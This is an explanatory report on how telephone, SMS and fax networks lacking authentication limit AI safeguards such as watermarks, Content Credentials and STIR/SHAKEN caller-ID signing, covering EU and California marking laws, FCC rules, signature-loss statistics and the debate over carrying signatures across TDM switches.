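# Telephone, SMS and fax networks without authentication as a limit on AI safeguards

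## What AI safeguards need from a communication channel

Telephone, SMS and fax networks carry little proof of who sent a message and none of how it was made. Many safeguards against AI misuse depend on such proof. An AI company marks what its system produces, or a telephone company signs the number a call comes from, and someone at the other end is supposed to check the mark or signature. This requires an *authentication hook*, a place in the channel where proof of origin can be attached, carried and checked. A *legacy channel* is a communication system still in use that was designed without such a hook.

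A hidden mark in AI-generated speech can warn the person who receives a call only if a phone or network checks for it. In a common fraud, a scammer copies half a minute of a woman's speech from a video she posted, uploads it to a commercial voice generator and types a script in which she has crashed her car and needs money. The generator adds an inaudible mark to the audio, which the company's own software can detect later. The scammer then calls her mother through an internet calling service that lets him enter the daughter's number as his own. (Showing a false number or sender name to the recipient is *spoofing*.) The mother's phone matches the number to her address book and displays her daughter's name. Neither her phone nor the two or three companies whose networks carry the call run the detector, so the mark goes unnoticed even if it survives the call.

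In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) compared a decade of research on detecting AI fakes with the harms on record. Voice-clone scams aimed at families made up a larger share of reported incidents than the elaborate corporate frauds that reach the news. Raza acknowledges that the incident data have reporting biases, but the research gap is easier to measure. None of 13 widely cited benchmarks for detectors tests detection in real time.

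Safeguards for such a call can show either who sent it or whether AI made it, and neither fact settles the other. A clinic can ring a patient from its own number with a synthetic voice, and a person can imitate a grandson from a spoofed number without AI. European law deliberately separates the two questions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty to mark AI output concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and that marking and detection tools should not process information about the creator. For the mother, knowing who sent the call would probably have been more useful. If her phone had shown that it did not come from her daughter's line, the quality of the clone would have mattered less, though a caller can get round that too with a good story about a lost phone.

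### Signatures, Content Credentials and watermarks

Sender authentication lets the receiving side confirm that a message comes from the number, internet domain or organisation it appears to come from. The main system for telephone calls is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which the caller's telephone company signs the number and the recipient's company checks the signature. Email has had a comparable system for sending domains, DKIM, since 2007.

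Both rest on digital signatures. The signer's computer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the computer reduces it to a short fingerprint and combines that fingerprint with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature fits the message. The test fails if someone has changed even one digit or signed with a different private key. The test alone does not show whose key it was, so the signer also presents a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a particular organisation. An authority the checker already trusts signs that certificate. A signature does not keep the message secret or show that it is true, so a telephone company can put a valid signature on a false number.

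Provenance data applies the same mathematics to a file. The leading format is Content Credentials, from an industry standards group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits a picture or recording attaches a signed record of which tool did what, along with a fingerprint of the content. A compatible program can read the record and confirm that nobody has altered it or the content since. The record can be detailed, but it is easy to lose. It is stored beside the image or sound in the file, so a screenshot or re-recording does not copy it. An ordinary phone call cannot carry the record because it does not transmit a file.

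A generator watermarks content by altering the pixels, sound samples or word choices in a pattern too slight for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. Google DeepMind's SynthID does this for images, video, audio and text. By May 2026, according to PPC Land, it had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in its use. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, started by marking its free users' output and announced that it would mark all its audio within weeks. The company reports that the mark survives trimming, speeding up, loss of metadata and conversion to another file type, but does not list transmission over a telephone line.

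The checking tools also don't suit a phone call, because they work on recordings. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, people can upload an image, video or audio clip to the Gemini chatbot or to a web page called SynthID Detector. ElevenLabs offers a free detector for its own audio. The mother in the example is listening to a live call and has perhaps a minute to decide.

According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI uses both watermarks and provenance metadata on its images because metadata carries more information and watermarks last longer. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes how a checker can sometimes use the identifier in an image's watermark to recover stripped metadata. But a negative result from either check proves little, because anyone can run a voice generator that adds no mark.

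### Four requirements, and how five channels meet them

Before any of these tools can protect the person who receives a message, the channel has to offer four things.

AI safeguards need a channel with a field for signed data that every network along the route passes on intact, and the field must be large enough to hold that data. The type of signature used in STIR/SHAKEN takes up 64 bytes, not counting the statement it covers or a pointer to the certificate. A single SMS holds 140 bytes, while a Content Credentials record usually takes up kilobytes.

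To carry a watermark, a channel needs enough fidelity to deliver the sound, picture or text without discarding the part that contains the hidden pattern. Watermarks are attractive on old networks because they need no separate data field, since in principle the proof travels inside the sound.

The receiving end also needs a checker with the right keys. This is not hard for signatures, because the keys for checking them are public. Watermarks are harder to check because detectors differ between marking systems. A telephone company that wanted to screen calls would have to run several detectors on the live audio of private conversations.

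Last, the result has to reach the recipient in time to matter, as a label on the screen, a spoken warning or a refusal to deliver. But Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, argued that too many overlapping AI labels would make it harder for people to find the context they need. Google has an interest in lighter rules, but the point applies to phones, where a warning competes for attention with a frightened voice.

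In the table, IP telephony means calls that companies set up with internet protocols. TDM telephony (time-division multiplexing) means the older switched network.

| Channel | Field for signed data | Fidelity for a hidden mark | Checker with the right keys | Way to warn or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP telephony | Yes, in the request that sets up the call | Limited: compressed speech, often narrowband | For the number, the recipient's telephone company; for AI marks, nobody | Yes: the company can label or block the call |
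| TDM telephony | None for a STIR/SHAKEN signature | Limited: narrowband sound, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz | None | Partly: companies can block on other grounds, such as calling patterns |
| SMS | None | Poor: too few words to hold a pattern | None | Partly: carriers and phones filter suspected spam |
| Fax | None for the page | Poor: usually a coarse black-and-white scan | None | Very little beyond blocking a number |
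| Email | Yes, in the header; attachments keep their own records | Good: attached files normally arrive unchanged | For the sending domain, the recipient's mail server; for AI marks, only a recipient who uploads the file | Yes: spam folder, warning banner, rejection |

Like the telephone network, email was designed without authentication, but its format made authentication easier to add. Anyone can add a line of text to an email header, and servers pass on lines they don't recognise. Mail providers could therefore adopt signatures one at a time, without replacing the machines in between. Email fraud continues, partly because a signature authenticates only the domain, and a fraudster can register a similar-looking one. But a bank's mail server can now prove that a message came from the bank's domain, while the bank's telephone calls often carry no equivalent proof.

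No channel in the table has an automatic check for AI marks. Upgrading from TDM to IP would provide the field for signed data, but someone would still have to build and run the check.

### Why the telephone network had no hooks

The engineers who designed telephone signalling had little reason to include proof of origin. For much of the twentieth century, a monopoly or a handful of companies ran each country's network, and only they could connect switches to it. When one company's switch passed along the calling number, the next company accepted it because the first had assigned that number to a physical line and billed for it. SS7, the signalling system that older telephone networks use to set up calls and carry SMS, relies on the same trust, and its security depended on keeping outsiders off the network.

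Cheap internet calling ended that condition. From the early 2000s, a small firm with a rented server could feed calls into the telephone network and let its customers' software set any calling number. Established carriers could not refuse every call whose number didn't match its line, because some mismatches are legitimate. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the example of a business that displays its main number on calls from its outgoing-only lines. When carriers trust calls from every other carrier, weak checks at one of them expose the whole network. The notice quotes Transaction Network Services, a telecoms services firm, as saying that years of countermeasures have shown that bad actors "will exploit call origination points with the weakest protections".

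### Legal duties to mark AI output

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires much of the marking that the fraudster's voice generator performed. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable. The European Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That grace period has just ended. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms.

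A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 and has since assessed as adequate, describes how to mark content. Its main requirement, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), is two layers of marking, for example signed metadata plus an imperceptible watermark. The code does not name a metadata format, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, judges that only C2PA meets the code's criteria. Signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that a checker need not try each company's tool. That would remove one obstacle to checking calls. The code offers almost nothing for text messages, because it exempts text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking and a single SMS holds at most 160 characters.

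Providers must give people access to detection results by the time of "first exposure", which the Commission, in its guidelines, takes to mean the moment when a person wants to verify something and opens the detector. On a live call, the recipient therefore has to start the check. The Commission also allows an exemption for real-time output that nobody records or passes on, if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to the output know that it comes from AI. A company's automated phone agent might qualify if it announces itself, which a separate rule on interactive systems requires anyway. For phone calls, the Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start, which a scammer using a cloned voice to impersonate someone's relative will not give.

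California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, postponed from January (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). It applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in the content, offer the option of a visible one, and provide a public detection tool (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The Act covers images, video and audio but not text. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, from 1 January 2027 large online platforms must detect whether content they distribute carries provenance data in a widely adopted standard format, and from 1 January 2028 makers of new cameras and recorders must offer users a hidden disclosure in what they capture.

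Neither law requires a telephone or SMS carrier to preserve a mark or check for one. The European Commission states that companies that only transmit other people's AI content are not "deployers" under the Act. It strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but they are not liable if they don't. A carrier that only connects a call fits that description. Telecoms companies, including NTT and Fastweb, are among the code's 266 signatories, which the European Commission (2026) listed on 18 November, but the code covers AI output that signatories generate or publish themselves, not the traffic they carry. In California, the duties fall on AI providers, online platforms, sites that host models for download, and device makers. A company that only delivers calls or texts between subscribers does not seem to belong to any of these groups. Even if a court classed one as a platform, its duty would be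 to detect standard provenance data, and neither an SMS nor a voice call has anywhere to put that data.

The FCC requires US telephone companies, with some exemptions, to provide proof about the calling number by using STIR/SHAKEN on their IP networks, the only networks where it works.

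## How caller-ID authentication works and where the signature is lost

Suppose a clinic calls a patient from its main line. The clinic's telephone company, the *originating provider*, puts the call on the network. Intermediate companies may carry it before the patient's company, the *terminating provider*, delivers it to her phone. If all of them use IP, they set up the call by passing along a short block of text called a SIP INVITE. SIP, the Session Initiation Protocol, is the common format IP telephone systems use to arrange calls. An INVITE begins with labelled lines, or headers, which give the number calling, the number called and some technical details. STIR/SHAKEN adds an Identity header to hold the signed proof.

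### Signing and checking the call

The clinic's phone company first decides how much it can vouch for. It gives the call an *attestation* of A if it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. The clinic's call gets an A because the clinic got its number from this company. B means the company knows the customer but cannot confirm that the customer may use the number, as can happen when a business gets its numbers from one company and places calls through another. C means the company only received the call from elsewhere, such as a foreign network, and vouches for neither the caller nor the number.

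The company's software then builds a token called a PASSporT (Personal Assertion Token). *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018) defined the basic format for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. STIR/SHAKEN adds the attestation and a tracing code. *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension* (Wendt and Barnes, 2026), a draft update to the 2019 standard, describes these additions. The clinic's token might contain the following.

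| Field | Value for this call | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | The signature method |
| ppt | shaken | The variety of PASSporT |
| typ | passport | The type of token |
| x5u | A web address | Where to find the signer's certificate |
| attest | A | The attestation |
| dest | 12025550143 | The number called |
| iat | 1796396400 | The time of the call in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10 a.m. in Washington on 4 December 2026 |
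| orig | 12025550187 | The number calling |
| origid | 5f0c2b1e-7a64-4d3b-9c18-2e6f4b90a7d1 | A code that the signer can match to a customer or an entry point on its network |

The software uses the company's private key to sign all of these fields together, then puts the fields and the signature in the Identity header. With a short web address, the token is about 400 characters long. The software signs the token but doesn't encrypt it, so any company that carries the call can read the fields, although the FCC's notices describe the information as encrypted. None of the fields describes the sound of the call.

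Intermediate companies are supposed to pass the header on unchanged. The patient's company then fetches the certificate from the address in the token, confirms that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key inside to check the signature. It also compares the two numbers and the time with the rest of the INVITE. This prevents a scammer from reusing the clinic's token in his own call. If he calls a different patient, the number called does not match, and if he calls the same patient the next day, the time is wrong.

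The patient's company can't check the attestation this way, because nothing else in the INVITE corresponds to it. As Wendt and Barnes explain, the attestation simply carries information from the signer to whoever reads the token, so the company has to take the A on trust. According to the FCC, companies feed the result into the analytics software used to decide whether to block a call or label it as suspected spam.

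### Who may sign calls

This trust depends on who can get a certificate. In the United States, the telephone industry runs the system. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body under the standards organisation ATIS, sets the rules and chooses a Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv. The Policy Administrator vets each telephone company and issues it a *service provider code token*, a permit to take part in the system that is not tied to any single call. The telephone company shows this permit to a Certification Authority, which issues the certificate for signing calls. Certificates expire, so the company needs a valid permit each time it renews, and iconectiv can shut it out by revoking the permit. The FCC counted 11 approved Certification Authorities in April 2026.

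In its report for 2025, STI-GA (2026) counted more than 1,900 authorised companies and described the system as by far the largest of its kind in the world. More than 550 of those companies joined that year, compared with a little over 100 in 2024. The increase followed an FCC order requiring every company with a duty to sign calls to use its own certificate. Previously, a small company could have its calls signed under a contractor's certificate. A contractor may still do the technical work, but the telephone company must choose the attestation itself.

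Fees for 2026 range from $450 for the smallest companies to $97,500 for the largest. In 2025 iconectiv revoked 99 permits because companies had not paid and another 99 because they had not supplied the data used to calculate the fee. It later reinstated 60 of the 198 companies. Removal for poor conduct was much rarer. The FCC had ordered the deletion of more than 2,000 non-compliant entries from its Robocall Mitigation Database, where telephone companies describe what they do about illegal calls. A company must be in the database to sign calls. STI-GA and iconectiv compared the deleted entries with their own list and found only 52 possible matches, and by the end of the year just seven companies faced revocation for this reason. Some of the others had refiled or had a second valid entry under an affiliate's name.

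The system also depends on the government and, for now, is mostly limited to the US. Because iconectiv checks applicants against FCC databases, the long federal shutdown of 2025 froze new authorisations. A foreign company may sign calls if it uses its certificate only for calls from US numbers. But before a US company can check a signature issued under another country's scheme, the two governance bodies must agree to trust each other. STI-GA expected at least one foreign body to apply in 2026.

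### What happens at a TDM link

Suppose one of the intermediate companies still uses a TDM switch. The call reaches it as an INVITE, and a device called a gateway translates this into the older network's signalling, normally SS7. The gateway copies the calling number, the called number and a few technical details. It leaves out the Identity header because SS7 has no field for it. The clinic's token would not fit anyway, since a traditional SS7 message holds at most 272 bytes. When the call returns to an IP network, a second gateway writes a new INVITE using only what the SS7 message contained.

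The patient's phone still rings and displays the clinic's number. But unless the companies have arranged to send the token separately over the internet, her telephone company receives the call without a signature. It cannot tell whether the call lost its signature on the way or never had one.

The company that owns the second gateway cannot reproduce the original signature, because it doesn't have the private key of the clinic's phone company and the SS7 message includes neither the attestation nor the tracing code. It can sign the call with its own key, but it has no grounds for an A because it has never dealt with the clinic. Wendt and Barnes reserve C for this situation, where a company receives a call from a gateway that does not support PASSporTs. A call that started with an A therefore arrives with a C at best.

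Losing the original signature also makes a fraudulent call harder to trace, because that signature identifies the company that put the call on the network. If it has been replaced by one with a C attestation, an investigator learns only where the call came back onto IP and has to work backwards, asking each company where it got the call.

TDM links also remove anything else in the Identity header. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2025), two trade bodies whose members include smaller competitors of the big carriers, warn that this loss affects Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN that can carry the caller's verified name, logo and reason for calling. If the industry added a signed statement to the header that a call uses a synthetic voice, TDM links would remove that too.

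### How many calls arrive signed

The main public figures come from two firms that sell remedies for the problem they measure. TransNexus sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, and runs a service that lets companies send signatures around TDM links. Its monthly posts go back to April 2021, and the latest is *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The firm collects data from telephone companies that use its products and calculates what share of the calls they receive from other companies are *signed at termination*, meaning that they still have a signature attached when they arrive.

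| Month | Signed at termination | Month | Signed at termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 45.3% | November 2025 | 43.5% |
| February 2025 | 42.8% | December 2025 | 44.4% |
| March 2025 | 41.4% | January 2026 | 44.9% |
| April 2025 | 42.5% | February 2026 | 44.5% |
| May 2025 | 42.3% | March 2026 | 42.7% |
| June 2025 | 40.4% | April 2026 | 42.3% |
| July 2025 | 38.2% | May 2026 | 45.6% |
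| August 2025 | 38.4% | June 2026 | 48.8% |
| September 2025 | 38.0% | July 2026 | 54.3% |
| October 2025 | 38.8% | August 2026 | 54.8% |

The August 2026 figure is the highest in the series. The previous peak was 49.3 per cent in October 2024, after which the figure fell for almost a year. In August 2026, 33.8 per cent of calls arrived with an A, 5.7 per cent with a B and 8.0 per cent with a C. These add up to 47.5 per cent, and TransNexus does not explain the other 7.3 points, up from 4.5 in April. The headline figure rose by 12.5 points between April and August, but calls with a known attestation account for only 9.7 points of that increase.

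The sudden improvement is also hard to interpret. In July 2026 the share of signed calls jumped by 5.5 percentage points, while the number of companies that TransNexus saw signing calls rose by only 1.8 per cent. A few busy routes switching to IP could produce such a jump, and so could a change in the group of companies that supply the data. That group does seem to change, since TransNexus described it as "well over a hundred" companies until January 2026 and as "hundreds" from February. In March the number of signing companies it observed fell by 13.5 per cent even though the number of authorised companies rose, and TransNexus called the fall surprising. The long rise since late 2025 is probably real, but a change of a point or two between months may mean very little.

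Transaction Network Services (TNS), the other firm, separates traffic by carrier size. In 2025, according to TNS (2026), 85 per cent of calls between seven of the largest US carriers were signed, and 93 per cent of those had an A. The seven are AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5 per cent of calls were signed. TNS attributes this to the smaller carriers' slow move to IP. It sells call analytics and had just launched a managed service to help such carriers make that move.

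The large carriers' signed share barely changed, from 85 per cent in 2023 to 86 per cent in 2024, so even on the best-connected routes about one call in seven lacks a signature. TNS (2025) reported that the signed share among the other carriers fell by nearly a quarter in 2024.

The two firms' results do not conflict, but they are not interchangeable. TransNexus counts calls that its customers receive from both large and small companies. TNS uses data from more than 500 operators and reports on separate groups of routes. Neither sample represents all US calls, and averaging the two would not give a national figure.

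### How much of the gap comes from stripping

Although only 42.8 per cent of calls arrive signed, TDM links did not necessarily strip the signature from the other 57.2 per cent, because some of those calls may never have been signed. The FCC came close to assuming otherwise in a notice of April 2025, which said that, by some estimates, as many as 57.2 per cent of calls "that may be signed by the originating provider" arrive unsigned. (The FCC dates the figure to January, but it comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2025* (2025).) INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance went further with an older number. They told the FCC that only about 24 per cent "of signed calls" had arrived with the signature intact, but the source quoted in their footnote refers to 24 per cent of all calls received.

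Many calls arrive unsigned because nobody signed them. The caller's phone company may run a TDM network, have an exemption or be breaking the rules. TransNexus measures only the share of calls that arrive signed, which is roughly the share signed at the start multiplied by the share of those signatures that survive the journey.

The share of signatures lost in transit depends on how many calls started out signed. With 42.8 per cent of calls signed on arrival, the loss is 57.2 per cent if every call started out signed, 46.5 per cent if 80 per cent did, 28.7 per cent if 60 per cent did, and zero if only 42.8 per cent did. For August 2026, the same reasoning allows a loss of between zero and 45.2 per cent.

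The upper limit is not quite firm either, because a call that loses its A signature at a TDM link and gets a C signature on the other side still counts as signed at termination. Some of the 8 per cent of calls that arrived with a C in August may be such calls, though others will have come from foreign networks and never had a signature before.

Between January and October 2025, the number of companies TransNexus saw signing calls rose from 1,009 to 1,472, but the share of calls that arrived signed fell from 45.3 to 38.8 per cent. TransNexus inferred that more calls were crossing TDM links, which strip signatures. The figures are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because much of the growth in signers came from the FCC's order on certificates, as TransNexus itself noted. A small company that used to have its calls signed under a contractor's certificate and then got its own would appear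 as a new signer without adding any signed calls.

An older comparison by TNS (2024) is better evidence. In 2023, 85 per cent of calls between the largest carriers were signed, but only 17 per cent of calls from those carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature. The same carriers originated both sets of calls, so a failure to adopt the technology at the start cannot easily explain the difference. If the large carriers signed calls to smaller companies as often as calls to each other, about four in five of those signatures were lost along the way. Some carriers may not sign calls that are about to leave on a TDM link, but those calls would still arrive unsigned because of the old link.

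A direct measurement would require matching records of the same calls from both ends. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance asked the FCC to make telephone companies report how many calls arrive with valid signatures and why signatures go missing, which would be close to a direct measurement.

### Why one old link wastes other companies' investment

A signature survives only if every link on the route uses IP, so modest gaps in coverage add up quickly. Suppose that each link has a 0.78 probability of being IP and that the links are independent of each other. The figure is only an illustration. The probability that a signature survives three links is then

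0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47.

Although more than three-quarters of the links use IP, fewer than half of the signatures survive a call that crosses three links. The share is 61 per cent with two links and 29 per cent with five. For 90 per cent of signatures to survive three links, about 96.5 per cent of links would have to use IP.

If 90 per cent of calls start out signed, this model predicts that 43 per cent will arrive signed, almost exactly what TransNexus found in February 2025. The match does not prove the model's assumptions right, because the result is nearly the same if only 60 per cent of calls start out signed and each link is IP 89 per cent of the time.

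Real links are not independent, so the share of calls that keep their signatures depends heavily on where the TDM links are, even if the average stays at 22 per cent of links. If the TDM links all lie on the same routes, 22 per cent of calls travel entirely over TDM and the other 78 per cent keep their signatures. If they are spread so thinly that no call crosses more than one, 66 per cent of calls cross a TDM link and only 34 per cent keep their signatures. TNS's figures suggest considerable clustering, since calls between the largest carriers mostly arrive signed and calls between smaller ones mostly do not.

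The same multiplication weakens each company's reason to upgrade. In the three-link example, a company that replaces its own link with one that always uses IP raises the survival rate from 47 to 61 per cent. The same upgrade would raise it from 19.5 to 25 per cent if the other two links used IP half the time, and from 70 to 90 per cent if they used it 95 per cent of the time. Early upgraders therefore get the least for their money, and a company whose customers' calls always cross another company's TDM switch gets no benefit on those calls.

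Most of the loss falls on companies other than the one with the old switch. The clinic's phone company has paid to vet its customer, obtain a certificate and run the signing software, and the patient's has paid for software to check signatures. An intermediate company with a TDM switch makes both purchases useless for that call, while its own service is unaffected. The FCC acknowledges that the loss of signatures in many cases negates what companies have invested in authentication. It adds that legitimate calls may be blocked or wrongly labelled as spam, which would harm the clinic too.

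Signature loss seems to affect smaller companies most. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance argue that the largest carriers can keep signatures intact by using their own IP networks or connecting directly to one another, while smaller competitors run into TDM links more often and cannot offer customers the same protection. The two groups have an interest in making this argument because they want the FCC to require IP connections, but TNS's figures for large and small carriers are consistent with their claim.

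The unsigned calls also reduce the value of the signatures that do arrive. If nearly every honest call were signed, the patient's phone company could treat a missing signature as a warning. But in TransNexus's data 45 per cent of calls arrive unsigned, so a company that blocked them all would cut off many clinics, schools and relatives. A scammer's unsigned call from a spoofed number can be hard to tell apart from these.

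TDM links may attract companies that have to sign their calls but don't want to be identified. A signature identifies the company that put a call on the network, and a single TDM link is enough to remove it. In late 2025 TransNexus suspected that some companies were deliberately sending calls over such links to "launder their identity". It offered no evidence beyond the low share of signed calls, and its monthly posts stopped mentioning the suspicion from January 2026.

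## Carrying signatures across old switches, and the dispute over requiring it

Telephone companies have two ways to get a signature past a TDM link. *In-band authentication* puts the essential information into the old network's call-setup messages. *Out-of-band authentication* sends the whole token over the internet while the call crosses the old switch. The standards organisation ATIS has published one in-band method and two out-of-band methods. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies with TDM equipment either to adopt an approved method or to move entirely to IP.

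### In-band: data in the old network's own messages

Suppose the clinic's call reaches a company that still uses TDM. With the in-band method, the gateway that translates the INVITE into SS7 copies some of the authentication information into a spare SS7 field. The next company reads that field, and when the call returns to IP, a second gateway uses it to write a new Identity header. The SS7 message has no certificate to prove who filled in the field, so each company trusts the field only because of its agreement with the neighbour that sent it.

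Every pair of companies connected by a TDM link needs such an agreement. When many companies connect through one transit switch, called a tandem, they all need a joint agreement. GCI, an Alaskan carrier, argued that one link without an agreement breaks the chain of trust, according to TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN*. Many rural exchanges in Alaska do not have SS7, so they have nowhere to put the data. Even with SS7, the spare field is not always available. USTelecom, a trade body for landline and broadband carriers, told the FCC that carriers might need up to four times as many TDM connections between them.

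The method exposes little private information, because only companies that already carry the call see the data. However, the field is often too small for extras such as Rich Call Data, and the company at the far end may have to re-sign the call under its own name. The patient's company would then see an A but not which company first gave it. ZipDX, a conferencing company, called the signer's identity the most important element of STIR/SHAKEN and wanted the FCC to discard the in-band method. None of the 17 first-round submissions summarised in TransNexus' *Comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN* advocated the method. TransNexus sells out-of-band software, so it has an interest in that result.

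### Out-of-band with several call placement services

A call placement service is an internet server that holds tokens for calls in progress. When the clinic's company sends out the call, it also publishes the token to one of these servers. The patient's company receives an unsigned call from a TDM link, requests the token matching the two telephone numbers from a server, and checks the signature as if it had come with the call. The two companies can use different servers, because the servers share tokens. The original signature arrives complete, including the signer's identity.

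Only the company that publishes the token and the one that retrieves it have to take part, so the companies in between don't have to change anything. But somebody has to approve the server operators, list them and issue their certificates. The FCC believes the bodies that already run STIR/SHAKEN could do this without unreasonable burden, while USTelecom doubted STI-GA could take on the extra oversight.

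ATIS warns that looking up a token may delay a call's connection, and that a call with a valid token may then appear unauthenticated. Companies whose own local exchanges use TDM also need new functions in those exchanges. USTelecom argued that the method therefore works only when the TDM link is in the middle of the route. The published standard, however, includes examples of calls that start and end on TDM.

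The server matches tokens to calls by number, so a scammer who knows that the clinic is ringing a patient can call her over a TDM link at the same moment and show the clinic's number. Her phone company may then attach the clinic's genuine token to his call. TNS warned the FCC about this problem, which engineers call a race condition. The scammer would have to act within seconds of the real call, so the attack does not suit mass robocalling, but it might suit someone who can prompt a bank to ring a particular customer. WTA, a trade body for rural carriers, thought such hijacking unlikely.

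The tokens also record who is calling whom and when, and US law restricts how telephone companies use and share such records. ATIS acknowledges that every server may have access to the calling patterns of every participating company. Supporters told the FCC that the standard had dealt with the privacy problem and that the remaining risks were comparable to those of an ordinary call. But only the companies that carry an ordinary call can see its details.

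### Out-of-band with one agreed service

ATIS approved a third method in December 2024 and suggests that it may be preferable for security reasons. The companies on either side of a TDM link agree on one call placement service, which can be private. The sending company leaves the token there and the receiving company collects it. If the next link also uses TDM, the receiving company publishes the token again to the service it has agreed on with the next company. Fewer outsiders see the records, and a scammer has less chance to interfere. TNS considers a private server significantly more secure than a public one.

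The drawback of agreed services is that the token is lost unless every company with a TDM link on the route takes part. Suppose a call crosses three TDM links between four companies, and each company has a 50 per cent chance of using the method. With several shared services, only the first and last companies need to take part, so the token arrives 25 per cent of the time. With agreed services, all four must take part, so it arrives about 6 per cent of the time. A company may also have to connect to several servers if its neighbours have chosen different ones.

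The FCC proposed to approve the in-band method and the out-of-band method that uses several services. It asked for more evidence on the newest standard because it did not know whether anyone sold equipment for it or used it. Teliax, a competitor of the large carriers, replied that it could deploy the standard quickly once the rules were in place.

### Why the 2021 deadline did not reach the old switches

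Congress meant authentication to cover old networks too. Under the TRACED Act of December 2019, companies had until 30 June 2021 to use STIR/SHAKEN on their IP networks and take "reasonable measures" to authenticate calls on their other networks. But the Act also told the FCC to delay the second requirement for companies that rely materially on non-IP networks until a method for authenticating calls on those networks had been developed and was "reasonably available". In 2020 the FCC granted this extension with no end date.

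Until then, companies could either upgrade fully or help to develop a method. NTCA (2025), the trade body for about 850 rural telephone and broadband companies, quotes the FCC's rule, which counted membership in a trade association working on a solution as helping. This gave companies with old switches a reason not to finish a method, because finishing one would end their extension. The FCC now asks whether some companies have withheld their agreement on a method to avoid investing in it.

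Extensions for small companies, by contrast, had end dates. Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer originally had until June 2023 to start signing calls on their IP networks. The FCC changed the deadline to June 2022 for those without their own network facilities, after finding that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. The remaining exceptions for IP calls are minor. One covers small companies that originate satellite calls, and according to the FCC only nine companies have claimed it.

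ATIS approved the first out-of-band method on 15 July 2021, two weeks after the deadline, and the current version of the in-band method in August 2022. In May 2022 the FCC asked whether it should require such a method, and in October it opened a separate inquiry. Respondents disagreed about whether the methods were ready, and the FCC did not make a proposal until two and a half years later.

Under that proposal, the extension would end, and companies would have two years after the rules took effect to complete the move to IP or adopt an approved method. Intermediate companies would also have to pass on any authentication information they received over TDM, unless they had to remove it for technical reasons or reasonably saw an imminent threat to their network's security. The two-year deadline is longer than the 10 to 15 months the FCC had earlier given companies to start signing on IP networks.

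The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. In May 2026 it still described the non-IP extension as ongoing and considered it irrelevant to the changes it was then proposing. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (July 2026) still cites the rule containing the extensions as current. The robocall rules the FCC adopted in November concern which internet calling companies may obtain telephone numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Even if the FCC adopted the two-year proposal this month, companies would have until at least the end of 2028 to comply. A separate FCC proposal would end their duties to connect with one another over TDM that same year.

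The May 2026 notice contains a smaller change for these calls. As the FCC describes it, every intermediate company would have to sign any unsigned call it received from a non-IP network. A larger share of calls would then arrive signed, but fraudulent calls would not be much easier to trace, because the new signatures would not identify the companies that first put the calls on the network.

### The case against a mandate

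Four trade bodies lead the opposition: CTIA for the mobile industry, NCTA for cable companies, USTelecom, and the Competitive Carriers Association, whose members include many smaller mobile companies. They argue that a company forced to buy equipment for a switch it plans to scrap will have less money to replace the switch. According to TransNexus's summary, NCTA called the methods an expensive "band-aid". The FCC regards a complete move to IP as the best solution, and the opponents ask why it would make companies pay for anything else.

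The FCC lets companies choose between upgrading and adopting a method, but Verizon said that significant legal and regulatory obstacles hinder upgrading in eight of the ten jurisdictions where it is the established local carrier. It expects its transition to take much longer than two years. According to TransNexus's report on the filing, Verizon would therefore have to fit one of the methods to switches it wants to retire. The Competitive Carriers Association raised a different problem for smaller carriers, saying that large local carriers refuse them IP connections on fair terms and that a mandate could leave them dependent on a single vendor.

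The charge that the methods are immature is mainly about whether they work together. If each company can choose its own method, neighbouring companies may choose different ones. Verizon predicted that every carrier would have to support every method and that the negotiations would outlast the move to IP. ATIS has concluded that the in-band and shared-server methods can operate on the same route, but that some companies may have to support more than one method for the information to get all the way through. Verizon's complaint therefore has some basis, though "every method" is probably an overstatement.

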